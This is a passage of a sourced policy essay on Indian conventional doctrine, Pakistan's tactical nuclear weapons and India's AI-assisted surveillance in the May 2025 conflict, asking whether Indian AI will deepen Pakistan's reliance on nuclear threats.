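# India, Pakistan and AI-enabled conventional forces: will Pakistan rely more on nuclear threats?

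## Cold Start and Pakistan's nuclear answer to it

India and Pakistan have fought several wars since 1947, and both tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. India has about five times Pakistan's population, ten times its economic output and more than twice as many soldiers. Pakistan partly compensates by threatening to use nuclear weapons first, including short-range ones against troops on a battlefield. India is now adding artificial intelligence to its conventional forces, using machine learning to combine sensor data, find and rank targets, and guide weapons. Some analysts expect Pakistan to respond by relying more on nuclear threats, while others expect it to build conventional missiles instead.

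Nuclear reliance is how much a state depends on its nuclear weapons for its security. Outsiders can judge it by the kinds of attack the weapons are meant to deter, how early in a crisis leaders invoke them, and how many the state keeps and at what readiness. These indicators can change independently. For example, a government may declare that its arsenal deters even small border attacks, then not mention the arsenal when one comes. The nuclear threshold is the level of attack at which a state would use the weapons, so a lower threshold means earlier use. Pakistan does not publish its threshold, and its officials consider the vagueness useful.

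Pakistan has looked to nuclear weapons to offset India's stronger conventional forces since its weapons programme began. Nayyar and Mian (2015), in *Searching for Method in the Madness*, date the decision to build a bomb to January 1972, weeks after the Indian army's victory had cost Pakistan its eastern half, now Bangladesh. One participant recalled that President Zulfikar Ali Bhutto kept asking his scientists how they could help against India's conventional superiority. The weapons later acquired a second use. Dalton and Perkovich (2016), in *India's Nuclear Options and Escalation Dominance*, suggest that Pakistani strategists may have concluded from a crisis over Kashmir in 1990 that they could back militant groups more openly, since fear of escalation would hold the Indian army back. Cold Start was India's attempt to find a way to retaliate despite the risk of escalation.

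### The slow mobilisation of 2001–02

In December 2001 gunmen attacked India's parliament. India blamed militants based in Pakistan and massed half a million troops on the border in Operation Parakram. At the time, the army kept most of its offensive power in three "strike corps", large armoured formations stationed in central India, while the "holding corps" near the border could defend but had little ability to attack. The strike corps needed about three weeks to arrive. By then Pakistan had mobilised too, American diplomats had urged India to wait, and Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, had promised a crackdown on militants. India no longer had a political case for attacking. The armies faced each other for months, but India never attacked.

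Dalton and Perkovich credit the mobilisation with winning some concessions, including a Pakistani ban on the militant group Lashkar-e-Taiba, but Indian officers were frustrated. Kanwal's *Cold start* quotes the interview that gave the new idea its name. General S. Padmanabhan, who had led the army through the mobilisation, asked why his holding corps could not do the strike corps' job "from a cold start". The army's senior commanders discussed the problem at a conference in April 2004.

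The plan, as analysts have since reconstructed it, would split the strike corps into about eight "integrated battle groups", each roughly an armoured brigade with its own infantry and artillery, and station them close to the border. After a terrorist attack that India traced to Pakistan, the groups would cross the border at several points within days. Lieutenant General Khalid Kidwai, who ran Pakistan's nuclear planning staff for nearly fourteen years, expected eight or nine formations to cross at once, within 48 to 96 hours. Each would seize a shallow strip of land, up to 50 kilometres deep according to *Pakistan's Tactical Nuclear Weapons and Their Impact on Stability* (Ahmed 2016). The groups would then stop, and India would hold the land as a post-war bargaining chip (French 2016).

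Speed was supposed to get the troops in before Pakistan could mobilise or foreign governments could intervene. The advances were to be kept shallow on the assumption that Pakistan would not use nuclear weapons if no single thrust endangered its survival. The whole plan depends on that assumption, and it is shaky. Lahore, Pakistan's second city, lies about 25 kilometres from the border, so a 50-kilometre advance in that sector would run past it. Indian commanders would also have to guess where Pakistan's nuclear threshold lay while several columns moved at once. Ladwig (2008), in *A Cold Start for Hot Wars?*, judged the doctrine still experimental, and warned that the better the army got at it, the more pressure politicians would feel to use it in a crisis.

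### Whether India ever adopted it

*The Enduring Power of Bad Ideas* (Sankaran, 2014) traces the literature on Cold Start to two commentaries from May 2004. One gave no evidence, and the other openly assumed the details. The doctrine that the Indian army released that October does not mention Cold Start. In 2010 the army chief, V. K. Singh, said that "there is nothing called 'Cold Start'", and the American ambassador reported in a secret cable that very senior officials denied ever endorsing it. Sankaran found one exception, an earlier army chief who in 2009 praised the "firming-up of the Cold Start strategy".

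Denials are easy to make, so what the army did with its forces is better evidence. In 2014 it still had its three strike corps in the middle of the country. Over eleven years, its tanks had increased from 3,898 to about 4,000, while its infantry fighting vehicles had fallen from 1,600 to 1,445. The air force, which would have had to use its aircraft to cover army columns, did not want to take part in the plan; a retired air vice-marshal called it "a concept dead at inception". The army had, however, added armoured brigades to some of the holding corps and cut the strike corps' mobilisation time from over three weeks to around one, according to The National Interest's *Integrated Battle Groups Are India's Response to Pakistan*.

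Even those who take the doctrine seriously disagree about how new it was. Ladwig (2008), in *An Overview and Assessment of the Indian Army's Cold Start Strategy*, saw the doctrine as a break with a fundamentally defensive tradition, whereas a Carnegie Endowment analysis (2020) treats it as a refinement of the large punitive offensives the army had always preferred.

Later events have both weakened and supported Sankaran's case. In January 2017 a new army chief, Bipin Rawat, acknowledged the doctrine by name. The army began to structure its first integrated battle group in 2019, and in November 2025 it exercised new all-arms "Rudra" brigades in its Southern Command. *Two decades of India's Cold Start Doctrine* also cites reorganised corps and better roads and railways near the border. India has also planned joint theatre commands, which would place army and air units under one commander and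 so weaken the air force's veto. However, India shifted part of its offensive strength towards China after the two armies clashed in Ladakh in 2020, and probably has only two strike corps left facing Pakistan. When Pakistan responded to the plan in 2011, India had not organised itself to carry it out, but it has since put parts of it in place.

### Nasr and full-spectrum deterrence

Pakistan's answer to Cold Start was the Nasr missile, also called Hatf-IX, which it first tested on 19 April 2011. Nasr has a range of about 60 kilometres and is launched from a truck that can drive away after firing. The military's press office said it carried "nuclear warheads of appropriate yield" and met a need to deter "evolving threats".

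Pakistan had described its policy as credible minimum deterrence, meaning an arsenal just large enough to deter an attack on the country. It now spoke of full-spectrum deterrence, meaning nuclear options at the tactical, operational and strategic levels to deter attacks of every size. Ahmed reports that Adil Sultan of the Strategic Plans Division, which manages the arsenal, described tactical weapons as deterring limited incursions, operational weapons a sizeable offensive, and strategic weapons all-out war. Jagatbir Singh, a retired Indian general, dates the policy's formal approval to September 2013 in *Pakistan Nuclear Rhetoric* (USI of India, 2023).

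Brigadier Zahir Kazmi, arms control adviser at the Strategic Plans Division, denies that any shift took place. His 2026 paper *Chaghai, Marka-e-Haq and Deterrence by Design* argues that the full-spectrum policy had always rested on the minimum one, and that 2011 merely brought its "formal expression". Whether or not he is right, Pakistan now says openly that its nuclear weapons deter small ground attacks as well as large ones, which is an increase by the first measure of reliance. Dalton and Perkovich think that battlefield weapons must also lower the threshold for nuclear use, because they are meant to be used earlier in the fighting.

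Kidwai has given the fullest public account of what the spectrum contains. In a speech in May 2023, he said Pakistan's weapons had ranges of "0 meters to 2,750 kilometers" and explosive yields in three tiers. The upper figure is the range of the Shaheen-III missile, which can reach India's Andaman and Nicobar Islands, where India might otherwise keep forces safe for a retaliatory strike. Jagatbir Singh says the zero could refer to frontline weapons with yields of a fraction of a kiloton or to nuclear land mines, neither of which Pakistan has shown, but he concedes that it may have been rhetoric.

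Pakistani officials disagree about what to call the country's shorter-range nuclear weapons. Kidwai said in 2015 that Pakistan had developed short-range, low-yield weapons, "also dubbed tactical nuclear weapons", to deter Cold Start, and Dawn (2024) reported him describing the country's tactical nuclear weapons as "weapons of peace". Kazmi denies that Pakistan has ever used the term for Nasr, arguing that "there is nothing tactical about nuclear weapons". He may be right about official press releases, but he is wrong about how senior Pakistanis talk, since Kidwai advises the National Command Authority, which controls the arsenal. Kazmi's wording is still useful for signalling to India that any nuclear explosion, however small, would have strategic consequences.

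### How many warheads it takes to stop a column

Tanks are hard to destroy with small nuclear weapons because their armour withstands heat and a good deal of blast, and commanders who expect a nuclear attack spread them out. The best-known calculation is in *The Limited Military Utility of Pakistan's Battlefield Use of Nuclear Weapons*, by the physicists Nayyar and Mian (2010). Their 2015 version assumes a burst 400 metres above a formation of tanks spaced 100 metres apart, or about 100 tanks per square kilometre. The right-hand columns below rescale their figures to a spacing of 300 metres, which puts a ninth as many tanks in the same area.

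| Yield (kilotons) | Destroyed by blast, 100 m apart | Disabled by radiation, 100 m apart | Destroyed by blast, 300 m apart | Disabled by radiation, 300 m apart |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | 110 | 1 | 12 |
| 5 | 32 | 190 | 4 | 21 |
| 10 | 48 | 290 | 5 | 32 |
| 15 | 64 | 360 | 7 | 40 |

The spacing between tanks matters more than the yield of the warhead. Suppose a battle group has 150 tanks and Pakistan wants to knock out half of them with five-kiloton warheads. If the tanks are 100 metres apart, three bursts are enough by blast alone. At 300 metres, it takes about 21 bursts, or some 170 for eight battle groups. If crews disabled by radiation are also counted, the total for all eight falls to about 30, although radiation sickness can take hours or longer to stop a crew from fighting. All these figures understate the number of warheads Pakistan would need, since they assume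 that every burst lands squarely on the formation and that no two overlap.

CLAWS, an Indian army think tank, reached a similar result for a combat group spread over 10 to 12 kilometres in each direction. It estimated that one burst of 8 to 10 kilotons would destroy or damage 10 to 12 vehicles, which fits the physicists' blast figures if the vehicles stand about 200 metres apart. CAPS (2023), another Indian think tank, quotes a Pakistani strategist, not a critic of the programme, who says that low-yield weapons would do inconsequential damage to dispersed armour and that Pakistan would need many 15- to 20-kiloton weapons instead.

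Pakistan may not have had enough plutonium for so many. Nasr is only 300 to 350 millimetres across, and Nayyar and Mian cite an estimate that a warhead narrow enough to fit would need perhaps twice the 4 to 5 kilograms of plutonium in an ordinary design. At that rate, Pakistan's entire 2014 stock of 150 to 200 kilograms would have been enough for 15 to 25 such warheads. The stock has grown since, but warheads for longer-range missiles also draw on it.

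Pakistan's battlefield nuclear weapons would probably explode on its own soil or in densely populated areas just across the border. In *Pakistan's Battlefield Nuclear Policy* (winter 2014–15), Sankaran estimated that civilian casualties could be in the tens of thousands.

Nasr is also difficult to control. Its range is 60 kilometres, so it has to travel close to the fighting, where the enemy may overrun it or cut its communications. If the National Command Authority keeps every decision to itself, the order to fire may come too late, but if it delegates authority to commanders in the field, one of them may fire because his own sector is collapsing. Sankaran recalls that in the 1965 war Pakistan lost badly near Kasur and won an important battle at Sialkot the next day; a commander at Kasur with nuclear missiles could not have known that the war was not lost. Pakistan's official position is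 that it will neither deploy Nasr forward nor delegate its use. Ahmed cites Feroz Hassan Khan, a former official of the Strategic Plans Division, who doubts this and expects that in a war the need for an effective weapon would override central control.

Sankaran also noted that Pakistan hardly needed Nasr. It could fire its older Abdali missile at a steep angle to land 60 kilometres away, and detonate a 15-kiloton warhead higher up to imitate the blast of a five-kiloton one. Nasr is therefore useful mostly as a signal. Moving a purpose-built battlefield weapon towards the border would send a message that moving an ordinary missile might not.

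### Massive retaliation and the Pakistani reply

India promises not to use nuclear weapons first. The January 2003 cabinet statement that made this official also widened India's threat to retaliate. India would respond to a nuclear attack on its territory "or on Indian forces anywhere", and its retaliation would be "massive", where a 1999 draft had said "punitive". Taken literally, the statement means that if Pakistan fired one nuclear-armed Nasr missile at Indian tanks inside Pakistan, India would retaliate with an attack intended to inflict unacceptable damage on Pakistan.

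Many people doubt that India would respond with massive retaliation if Pakistan used tactical nuclear weapons against Indian troops on Pakistani soil. India would have lost some tanks and their crews, and Pakistan would still have weapons to hit Indian cities after India retaliated. Kidwai has said that Pakistan's reply to massive retaliation would be "as severe if not more". Some Indian and American strategists have therefore urged India to acquire its own tactical nuclear weapons so that it could respond in kind. Dalton and Perkovich advise against this. They argue that India lacks the equipment and procedures for limited nuclear strikes, and that Pakistani commanders who feared losing their missiles would be under more pressure to fire them. They add that India does not need such weapons unless it intends to send troops into Pakistan.

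Pakistani officials say the calculations about tanks miss Nasr's purpose, which is to deter a war rather than win one. Kidwai said in 2015 that its main purpose was "to ensure that war will not break out", and that if deterrence failed "some kind of a mad doctrine will come into play". On this view, a weapon that destroys only four tanks can still deter India because India fears what would follow its use. Sultan compares the posture with NATO's in the Cold War, when the alliance also threatened to use nuclear weapons first against a larger army.

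The reply has force, but it makes deterrence depend on Pakistan's resolve rather than on the weapons' physical effects. India has to believe that Pakistan would start a nuclear war on its own land over a strip of territory that India says it will give back. Naeem Salik, another former official of Pakistan's Strategic Plans Division, argues that a threat to stop an army in the field, rather than punish a country afterwards, "entails actual nuclear war fighting" whether or not the government says so. Kidwai also weakened the case for battlefield nuclear weapons when he spoke in 2015 of "a healthy balance between the conventional forces". Nayyar and Mian ask why Pakistan needs these weapons at all if that balance exists.

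The historical record cannot show that Nasr deters India. India has not sent an armoured force into Pakistan since the missile was first tested in 2011, but it also held back in 2002 and after the 2008 Mumbai attacks, before the missile existed. The political scientist Vipin Narang credits Pakistan's nuclear posture with directly deterring India. Dalton and Perkovich think this is probably overstated, because India's civilian leaders had their own reasons for caution, chiefly concern for economic growth.

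### Balakot and "quid pro quo plus"

In February 2019 a suicide bomber killed about 40 Indian paramilitary police in Kashmir. Indian jets then bombed what India called a militant training camp near Balakot, in undisputed Pakistani territory. India sent no ground troops across the border and held no land, so Pakistan's missile for stopping tank columns had no target. Pakistan had claimed that full-spectrum deterrence covered attacks of every size, but it did not prevent the air strike.

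Pakistan answered the next day with conventional air strikes. In the fighting that followed, it shot down an Indian fighter, captured the pilot and soon sent him home. Speaking in London in February 2020, Kidwai claimed that Pakistan had shot down two aircraft, and said that its pilots had deliberately bombed close to a place Indian commanders were visiting, without trying to kill anyone. Jagatbir Singh rejects this account as far from reality. Kidwai called the policy "quid pro quo plus", meaning that Pakistan would meet a conventional strike with a somewhat harder one and would not let India establish a "new normal" of raids across the border.

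Under that policy, conventional forces answer a limited strike, so Pakistan can invoke its nuclear weapons later and, by the second measure, rely on them less. Its leaders still talked about nuclear weapons. In September 2019, after India had revoked the special status of its part of Kashmir, Prime Minister Imran Khan warned the United Nations of a possible nuclear war. Jagatbir Singh interprets Kidwai's "0 meters" remark of 2023 as a response to the growing belief that Balakot had exposed Pakistan's nuclear threats as a bluff. Pakistan has since developed its conventional response further. It answered Indian missiles and drones with conventional strikes in the May 2025 conflict, and that August it announced an Army Rocket Force Command for conventional missiles.

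## India's AI-enabled surveillance and strike in the May 2025 conflict

On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people at a tourist meadow near Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir. The Resistance Front, an offshoot of Lashkar-e-Taiba, claimed the attack and then withdrew the claim. India blamed Pakistan and on 23 April suspended the treaty under which the two countries share the Indus rivers. Pakistan denied any part in the attack, called it a "false flag" operation and offered to join an investigation. India refused the offer.

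### Four days of fighting

Shortly after midnight on 7 May, India hit nine sites it described as terrorist camps. Seven were in or near Kashmir, and the Indian army appears to have struck those with guided artillery and drones. The other two, at Muridke and Bahawalpur, were deep in Pakistani Punjab. India attacked them partly with cruise missiles, which it had never fired at Pakistan before. It avoided Pakistani military targets and said it would stop there if Pakistan did. Within hours Pakistan had shot down at least two Indian fighters.

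Over the next two nights Pakistan sent waves of drones, most of them cheap and basic, to probe Indian air defences. Ladwig (2026), in *Battlefield Lessons of Operation Sindoor*, cites an estimate of more than 300 drones in the first large attack and about 600 in the second. India responded by attacking Pakistani air-defence radars, and in the early hours of 10 May it struck at least eleven military sites, including the air bases at Nur Khan, Sargodha and Jacobabad. That morning Pakistan launched Operation Bunyanum Marsoos against Indian bases, firing conventionally armed ballistic missiles at India for the first time. It may have fired one before India's strikes began, since Indian defences apparently intercepted a missile near Sirsa just after midnight.

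The two armies' operations chiefs agreed a ceasefire by telephone that afternoon, after American diplomats had passed messages between the governments. The fullest early account, political scientist Christopher Clary's *Four Days in May* (Stimson Center, 2025), puts the death toll at fewer than 200, including more than 50 people killed by firing across the Line of Control in Kashmir. Both governments claimed victory, and their accounts of almost every episode differ.

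| Episode | India's version | Pakistan's version | Independent evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strikes of 7 May | Killed over 100 terrorists | Killed 40 civilians | Many militants unlikely to have been present, since Pakistan had warning (Stimson Center) |
| Air battle of 7 May | Lost no pilots; gave no early figure for aircraft | Shot down six Indian jets | At least two lost (Ladwig); up to four (Stimson Center) |
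| Pakistani drones, 7–9 May | Several hundred attacks, little damage | Denied launching any until the last night | Videos show Indian defences firing; little sign of damage (Stimson Center) |
| India's strikes of 10 May | Hit air bases, radars and command centres | Defended Rafiqui air base | Satellite images show damage at most of the air bases India named (Stimson Center) |
| Pakistan's strikes of 10 May | "Limited damage" at four places | "Major damages" at 15 air bases | No clear visual evidence of serious damage (Stimson Center) |

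### From the sensor to the commander

Lieutenant General Rajiv Kumar Sahni, who ran the army's information systems during the conflict, explained the role of AI to reporters on 6 October 2025. According to ThePrint's *Op Sindoor is India’s first AI-enabled operation*, the army combined 23 software applications to follow the battle and assess its strikes. The applications used data from drones, radars, satellites and intercepted signals.

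The Electronic Intelligence Collation and Analysis System handled the intercepts. Every radar or radio transmits on certain frequencies and has a recognisable signature. Indian agencies had recorded the frequencies and signatures of Pakistani equipment for about 26 years, noting where each set had moved and which unit held it. The army trained a model on this archive. It could then match a new intercept to a known piece of equipment, whose past movements helped to predict where the gun or missile unit using it would be.

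A second system, Trinetra, worked with the army's Sanjay surveillance network to give commanders a shared picture of the battlefield. Small language models helped collate and analyse the incoming data. AI tools also assessed threats and reviewed events from the previous three hours. Heat maps in the joint control centre helped officers decide where to send resources.

Another application predicted the weather up to 200 kilometres inside Pakistan. Artillery crews need such forecasts because wind can push a shell far off course over a long flight. Reports of the briefing differ on whether the forecasts covered 48 or 72 hours.

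Sahni said that humans remained "in the loop" throughout, with the software advising officers, who made the decisions. He also said that AI had shortened the "kill chain", the sequence from detecting a target to striking it, but the press reports give no figure for the time saved. Engineers modified the signals application during the fighting.

### What the 94 per cent counted

Sahni's most quoted claim is that the system was 94 per cent accurate. The Tribune's headline, *AI enables 94 per cent accuracy in targeting enemy assets*, applies the figure to targeting, but Sahni made the narrower claim that the modelling and live data let the army pinpoint where a machine "such as a gun or missile unit, would be located on the border". Rediff's *How AI Led the Charge in Op Sindoor* (2025) gives the figure as "over 90 per cent" and applies it to tracking Pakistan's sensors, their signatures, their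 movements and the units they belonged to.

In both versions the number refers to how well the army identified and located Pakistani equipment, not to the share of shells or missiles that hit their targets. The reports do not explain how many predictions the army checked, how close a prediction had to be to count as correct, or how anyone established where the equipment actually was.

The figure also leaves out whatever the system failed to find. Suppose Pakistan had 100 guns along a stretch of border, and the system gave positions for 50 of them and got 47 right. It would be 94 per cent accurate but would have missed 53 guns. The figure also does not measure how well the system would find hidden nuclear launchers. Their crews could keep moving and keep their radios off, and an archive of intercepted signals is least useful against units that do not transmit.

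### Missiles, decoys and radars

Ladwig credits India's military results to surveillance closely tied to strike, along with decoys, loitering munitions, cruise missiles and networked air defence. His explanation does not include AI. India opened the conflict without suppressing Pakistan's air defences, probably to show restraint, and lost aircraft. An Indian defence attaché later attributed the losses to political limits on striking military targets, though senior commanders deny that politicians interfered.

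India changed its method on 8 May, sending Israeli-made Harpy and Harop loitering munitions, which can circle over an area until they detect a radar and then dive into it. It also flew Banshee target drones, apparently as decoys. Pakistani crews had to either keep their radars on and risk attack or switch them off and lose radar coverage. Pakistan was similarly using its own drones to make Indian radars switch on and reveal their positions. Arab News' *Pakistan says India sending drones to detect location of weapons system* (2025) reported Pakistani defence minister Khawaja Asif's accusation that India was doing the same, along with a Pakistani count of 77 drones shot down.

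By 10 May India could get BrahMos and SCALP cruise missiles through to runways and hangars without sending a pilot across the border. India did not need a model trained on 26 years of radio signals to find air bases, because their locations are fixed. AI probably mattered more along the border, where the army was looking for mobile guns and missile units. It may also have helped India choose targets and assess damage faster elsewhere, but there is no public evidence to measure this.

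The role of AI in India's air defence is also disputed. In South Asian Voices in January 2026, Bilal Khan called the army's air-defence network, Akashteer, "fully AI powered". Vikramaditya, an Indian naval captain, instead lists it in *Artificial Intelligence and the Transformation of Modern Warfare* among systems that follow predefined rules. Ladwig's description fits either label. Akashteer and the air force's command network combined optical sensors, short bursts of radar, signals intelligence and civilian reports into a live picture of the sky. Upgraded older guns and jammers then dealt with many of the small drones.

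### The networks India lacks

Vikramaditya is much less impressed than Sahni with India's progress. He thinks India is "two steps behind" in military AI, because it has not finished connecting its forces to one another, let alone built AI on top of those connections. The army, navy and air force run separate data links and information systems. The services have no common vocabulary for labelling units, places and events, so a model trained on one service's data may fail on another's. Analysts still review hours of drone footage by hand. India also has no AI system that combines several kinds of intelligence to propose targets, and no systematic programme to label its surveillance data for training.

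That last point is hard to reconcile with Sahni's 26-year archive. The archive is most likely a real but narrow exception, covering radio and radar signals but not the images and other data that a wider system would need. Sahni said the navy and air force could use the army's data, but access to a shared feed is much less than the joined-up system Vikramaditya wants. Both men also had reasons for their emphasis, since Sahni was presenting a success to the press and Vikramaditya was arguing for a large investment programme.

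India has announced several projects that could narrow the gap. Sahni expected a military large language model to be working within six months of his briefing. Khan lists plans to speed up the launch of 52 AI-based satellites over five years, an air force proposal to buy high-altitude "pseudo-satellites", and an army plan for using AI to process battlefield information. In May 2025 the defence minister approved the development model for a stealth fighter that is expected to use AI to plan missions and detect threats. Most of these projects were still plans when Khan wrote. More satellites and aircraft would also add to the data that India already struggles to combine.

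### Pakistan's Chinese-supplied network

Pakistan's greatest success of the conflict also came from linking sensors to weapons. Its air force flew Chinese J-10C fighters armed with long-range PL-15 missiles, and its ground defences included the Chinese HQ-9. The National Bureau of Asian Research's *The May 2025 India-Pakistan Conflict* lists India's losses as a Rafale, a Mirage, a MiG-29 and a Sukhoi-30.

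Some analysts think Pakistan's Erieye radar aircraft guided the missiles for part of their flight. The fighters could then have fired with their own radars off, leaving Indian pilots little warning until the missiles' seekers switched on near the end. That explanation is plausible but unproven. An American official told Reuters that J-10s had shot down Indian aircraft, while a retired Indian general thinks the HQ-9 is the more likely cause of the losses. India recovered unexploded PL-15s on its own soil, so at least some of them missed. Pakistan could not repeat its success after 7 May.

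Indian officials also accuse China of giving Pakistan "live inputs" on Indian deployments during the fighting. Pakistan denies it, and Ladwig found no independent confirmation. He considers such help plausible because Pakistan's aircraft, data links and air defences are largely of Chinese origin and China watches the region from space. Vikramaditya, who worries about this cooperation, concedes there is no confirmed evidence of shared real-time data links.

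Pakistan also has its own AI programme. In 2020 its air force set up the Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Computing, which works on threat recognition, data fusion and electronic warfare. South Asian Voices describes the centre's work as mostly local development and training. Since the conflict, Pakistan has confirmed a plan to buy 40 Chinese J-35 stealth fighters, and says China has offered it KJ-500 radar aircraft and the HQ-19 air-defence system. India cannot count on a lasting lead in surveillance and targeting, because Pakistan can buy much of what it needs from China, which is ahead of India in military AI.

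### Nuclear signals and the National Command Authority

Pakistan said little about nuclear weapons during the crisis. The Arms Control Association's *Ceasefire Halts India, Pakistan Missile Exchange* quotes Asif as saying on 28 April that Pakistan would use them only if "there is a direct threat to our existence", a much narrower condition than full-spectrum deterrence implies. Pakistan also test-fired a ballistic missile on 3 May, before the fighting began. India kept its ground forces from threatening an invasion, so, as at Balakot, Pakistan's battlefield nuclear weapons had no tank columns to deter. *Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis* (McClafferty, 2026) identifies the threat of invasion as one of Pakistan's nuclear red lines.

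American officials were nevertheless alarmed. On the evening of 9 May, Pakistan time, before the heaviest strikes began, Vice President JD Vance called India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, to warn of a "dramatic escalation" based on new intelligence. Clary of the Stimson Center raises the possibility that the United States had seen a change in the readiness of Pakistan's nuclear forces. McClafferty cites a later Wall Street Journal report suggesting that the intelligence was instead about an Indian BrahMos launch. If Clary's suggestion were right, Pakistan would have relied on its nuclear arsenal more than its public statements showed.

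The strike on Nur Khan a few hours later increased the concern. The base is just over a mile from the Strategic Plans Division, according to a Reuters reconstruction carried by BusinessWorld. One official who visited the base said the attack had damaged two roofs and the hangar of a refuelling aircraft, while an Indian officer said it had hit an operations command centre. Former Indian officers told McClafferty that India had not been aiming at nuclear facilities, though one of them did see the location as a message that India could reach anywhere in Pakistan. Pakistani commanders could have taken the strike as practice for an attack on their nuclear command.

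Rumours also circulated that India had hit a nuclear storage site in the Kirana Hills, near Sargodha. India's air force denied it, and in May 2025 Clary found almost no evidence for it. Ladwig has since reported that satellite images confirm strikes on the entrances to underground complexes near the Sargodha and Murid air bases. Sargodha is reputed to hold part of Pakistan's warhead stockpile. Ladwig found no evidence that India was targeting nuclear weapons, but his account makes it harder to dismiss the worry that Indian missiles landed close to some.

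At about 7:30 a.m. on 10 May, Reuters reported that, according to Pakistan's military, Prime Minister Shehbaz Sharif had called a meeting of the National Command Authority. By 10:30 a.m. Asif had contradicted this. The Kathmandu Post's *Pakistan minister denies nuclear body meeting after offensive launched on India* (2025) reports him saying that the Authority had not met and had no meeting scheduled. To Vima's *India Pakistan clash intensifies as missiles fly nuclear meeting ruled out* quotes him calling the nuclear option "a very distant possibility" that people should not even discuss for now.

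Pakistani scholars still give different accounts of whether the Authority met. Akhtar (2026), in *Stability under Pressure*, states that Pakistan did not convene it and treats this as deliberate restraint. Tasleem (2026), in *How the bomb failed to deliver security in Pakistan*, leaves the question open. She thinks the reports mattered either way, because they brought nuclear command into public discussion and made a ceasefire more urgent.

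Akhtar is probably right that no meeting took place, but she attributes the story to "early reporting and rumor cycles", although Reuters got the announcement from Pakistan's military. Announcing a meeting can work as a nuclear signal even if the meeting never happens, and this announcement came at a useful moment. The American secretary of state, Marco Rubio, spoke to Pakistan's army chief, Asim Munir, at around 8 that morning and appears to have secured his agreement to seek a ceasefire during that call or soon after. Clary thinks the announcement may have prompted the call, though the order of events is uncertain.

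If it was a signal, Pakistan sent it late and withdrew it within about three hours. By then India had already bombed Pakistani air bases and Pakistan had answered with conventional missiles. Clary judges that both countries made fewer open nuclear threats than in many of their earlier crises, even though the conventional fighting was far heavier than in 2019.

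## The case that Indian AI deepens Pakistan's reliance on nuclear threats

Several researchers in Islamabad expect India's new weapons to make Pakistan rely more on its nuclear arsenal, despite any restraint it showed in May 2025. They write mostly about "strategic non-nuclear weapons", meaning conventional, cyber and space weapons that can do things that once required nuclear weapons, such as disabling an opponent's nuclear forces. *India's Acquisition of Strategic Non-Nuclear Weapons in the Third Nuclear Age* (Khan, Masood and Saqib, 2025) includes hypersonic missiles, cruise missiles, anti-satellite weapons, lasers and missile defences in this category. AI is one item on a long list, but it makes several of the others more useful by helping to locate targets for precise missiles.

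In *The Militarisation of AI and Evolving Nuclear Doctrines in South Asia* (Australian Institute of International Affairs), Dalir Khan lists a lower nuclear threshold among the dangers of military AI but says little about how AI would lower it. It could do so in at least four ways. India's growing conventional lead could leave nuclear threats as Pakistan's cheapest counterweight. Better Indian tracking could put Pakistan's mobile launchers at risk. Shorter warning times could push Pakistan to ready its weapons sooner. And Pakistan could mistake an Indian conventional missile for a nuclear one.

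### A wider conventional gap

Khan and her co-authors expect the new weapons to widen India's conventional and technological lead. Pakistan, with its far smaller economy, cannot match India in systems such as satellites. But it already has nuclear warheads, and it can extend its nuclear threats to a new kind of attack with little more than a public statement. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025), in *Pakistan nuclear weapons, 2025*, cite a US intelligence assessment that Pakistan will keep developing battlefield nuclear weapons "to offset India's conventional military advantage". They expect Pakistan's arsenal to level off unless India significantly expands its own or builds up its conventional forces further.

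Khan and colleagues want Pakistan to declare that precision strikes on critical infrastructure, and drone attacks deep inside the country, count as acts of war. They also want it to signal that attacks on command centres, nuclear sites or military bases could bring "a broader retaliation". That would extend full-spectrum deterrence from tank columns to drones. Aqeel Akhtar, in an article for the Islamabad think tank CISS (2026), prefers to keep the red lines vague, because India could fight a limited war just below fixed ones.

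Either way, Pakistan would struggle to make its nuclear threats credible. To deter another round of strikes like those of 10 May 2025, it would have to persuade India that it would start a nuclear war over a damaged runway. Khan and colleagues would have Pakistan rely partly on such threats, but much of their advice is conventional: better surveillance, electronic warfare, newer missiles and a joint cyber command.

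### Finding, hitting and intercepting

A more serious danger for Pakistan would be losing its nuclear weapons. Pakistan's deterrent depends on its second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing an attack. Counterforce attacks aim to destroy that capability. Ahyousha Khan (2025), in *India's Strategic Non-Nuclear Weapons*, argues that India is moving towards "damage limitation", which means destroying most of Pakistan's nuclear weapons and shooting down any of the rest that Pakistan launches.

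She draws on *India's Counterforce Temptations* (2019), in which the political scientists Clary and Narang asked what India could do if Pakistan used a battlefield nuclear weapon against Indian troops. India's threat of massive retaliation was hard to believe, and a small nuclear response would leave Pakistan free to hit Indian cities next. Some Indian officials were therefore drawn to a third option, destroying Pakistan's few dozen long-range weapons at once. Shivshankar Menon, India's national security adviser until 2014, wrote that Pakistani use of a tactical weapon would free India to launch "a comprehensive first strike". Lieutenant General B. S. Nagal, a former commander of India's nuclear forces, called in 2019 for round-the-clock surveillance to find and track an adversary's nuclear weapons so that India could destroy them.

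Such a strike needs three capabilities, and they work only together:

- **Finding.** In 2003 the images from India's best satellite had a resolution of about six metres. By 2018 the figure was 65 centimetres, sharp enough to tell one type of missile from another. India had also bought more long-range Israeli drones, which could circle over a storage site and follow any launcher that drove out.
- **Hitting.** India was building more accurate missiles and keeping some in sealed canisters, probably with warheads already fitted, so that it could fire them within minutes.
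- **Intercepting.** If India destroyed 90 per cent of Pakistan's long-range nuclear missiles, about five would remain. That is enough to deter any reasonable Indian leader, unless missile defences could stop all five.

Clary and Narang doubted that India could destroy enough Pakistani weapons for India's defences to handle the rest. It "almost certainly cannot do so today", they wrote, and they were unsure it ever could. Their best evidence is the American hunt for Iraq's mobile Scud missiles in 1991. Coalition aircrews flew nearly 1,500 strikes against the launchers and believed they had destroyed about 80. They had probably destroyed none and hit decoys and fuel trucks instead. India in 2018 had better drones than the Americans had in 1991, but Clary and Narang thought its overall advantage was modest.

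Pakistan's aircraft would be another problem for India. Two warheads for each of the eleven main air bases makes 22, and one for each of the other long runways adds 24. If the Mirage 5 can use shorter runways, India would need 43 more, for a total of 89 warheads, not counting any for missile launchers.

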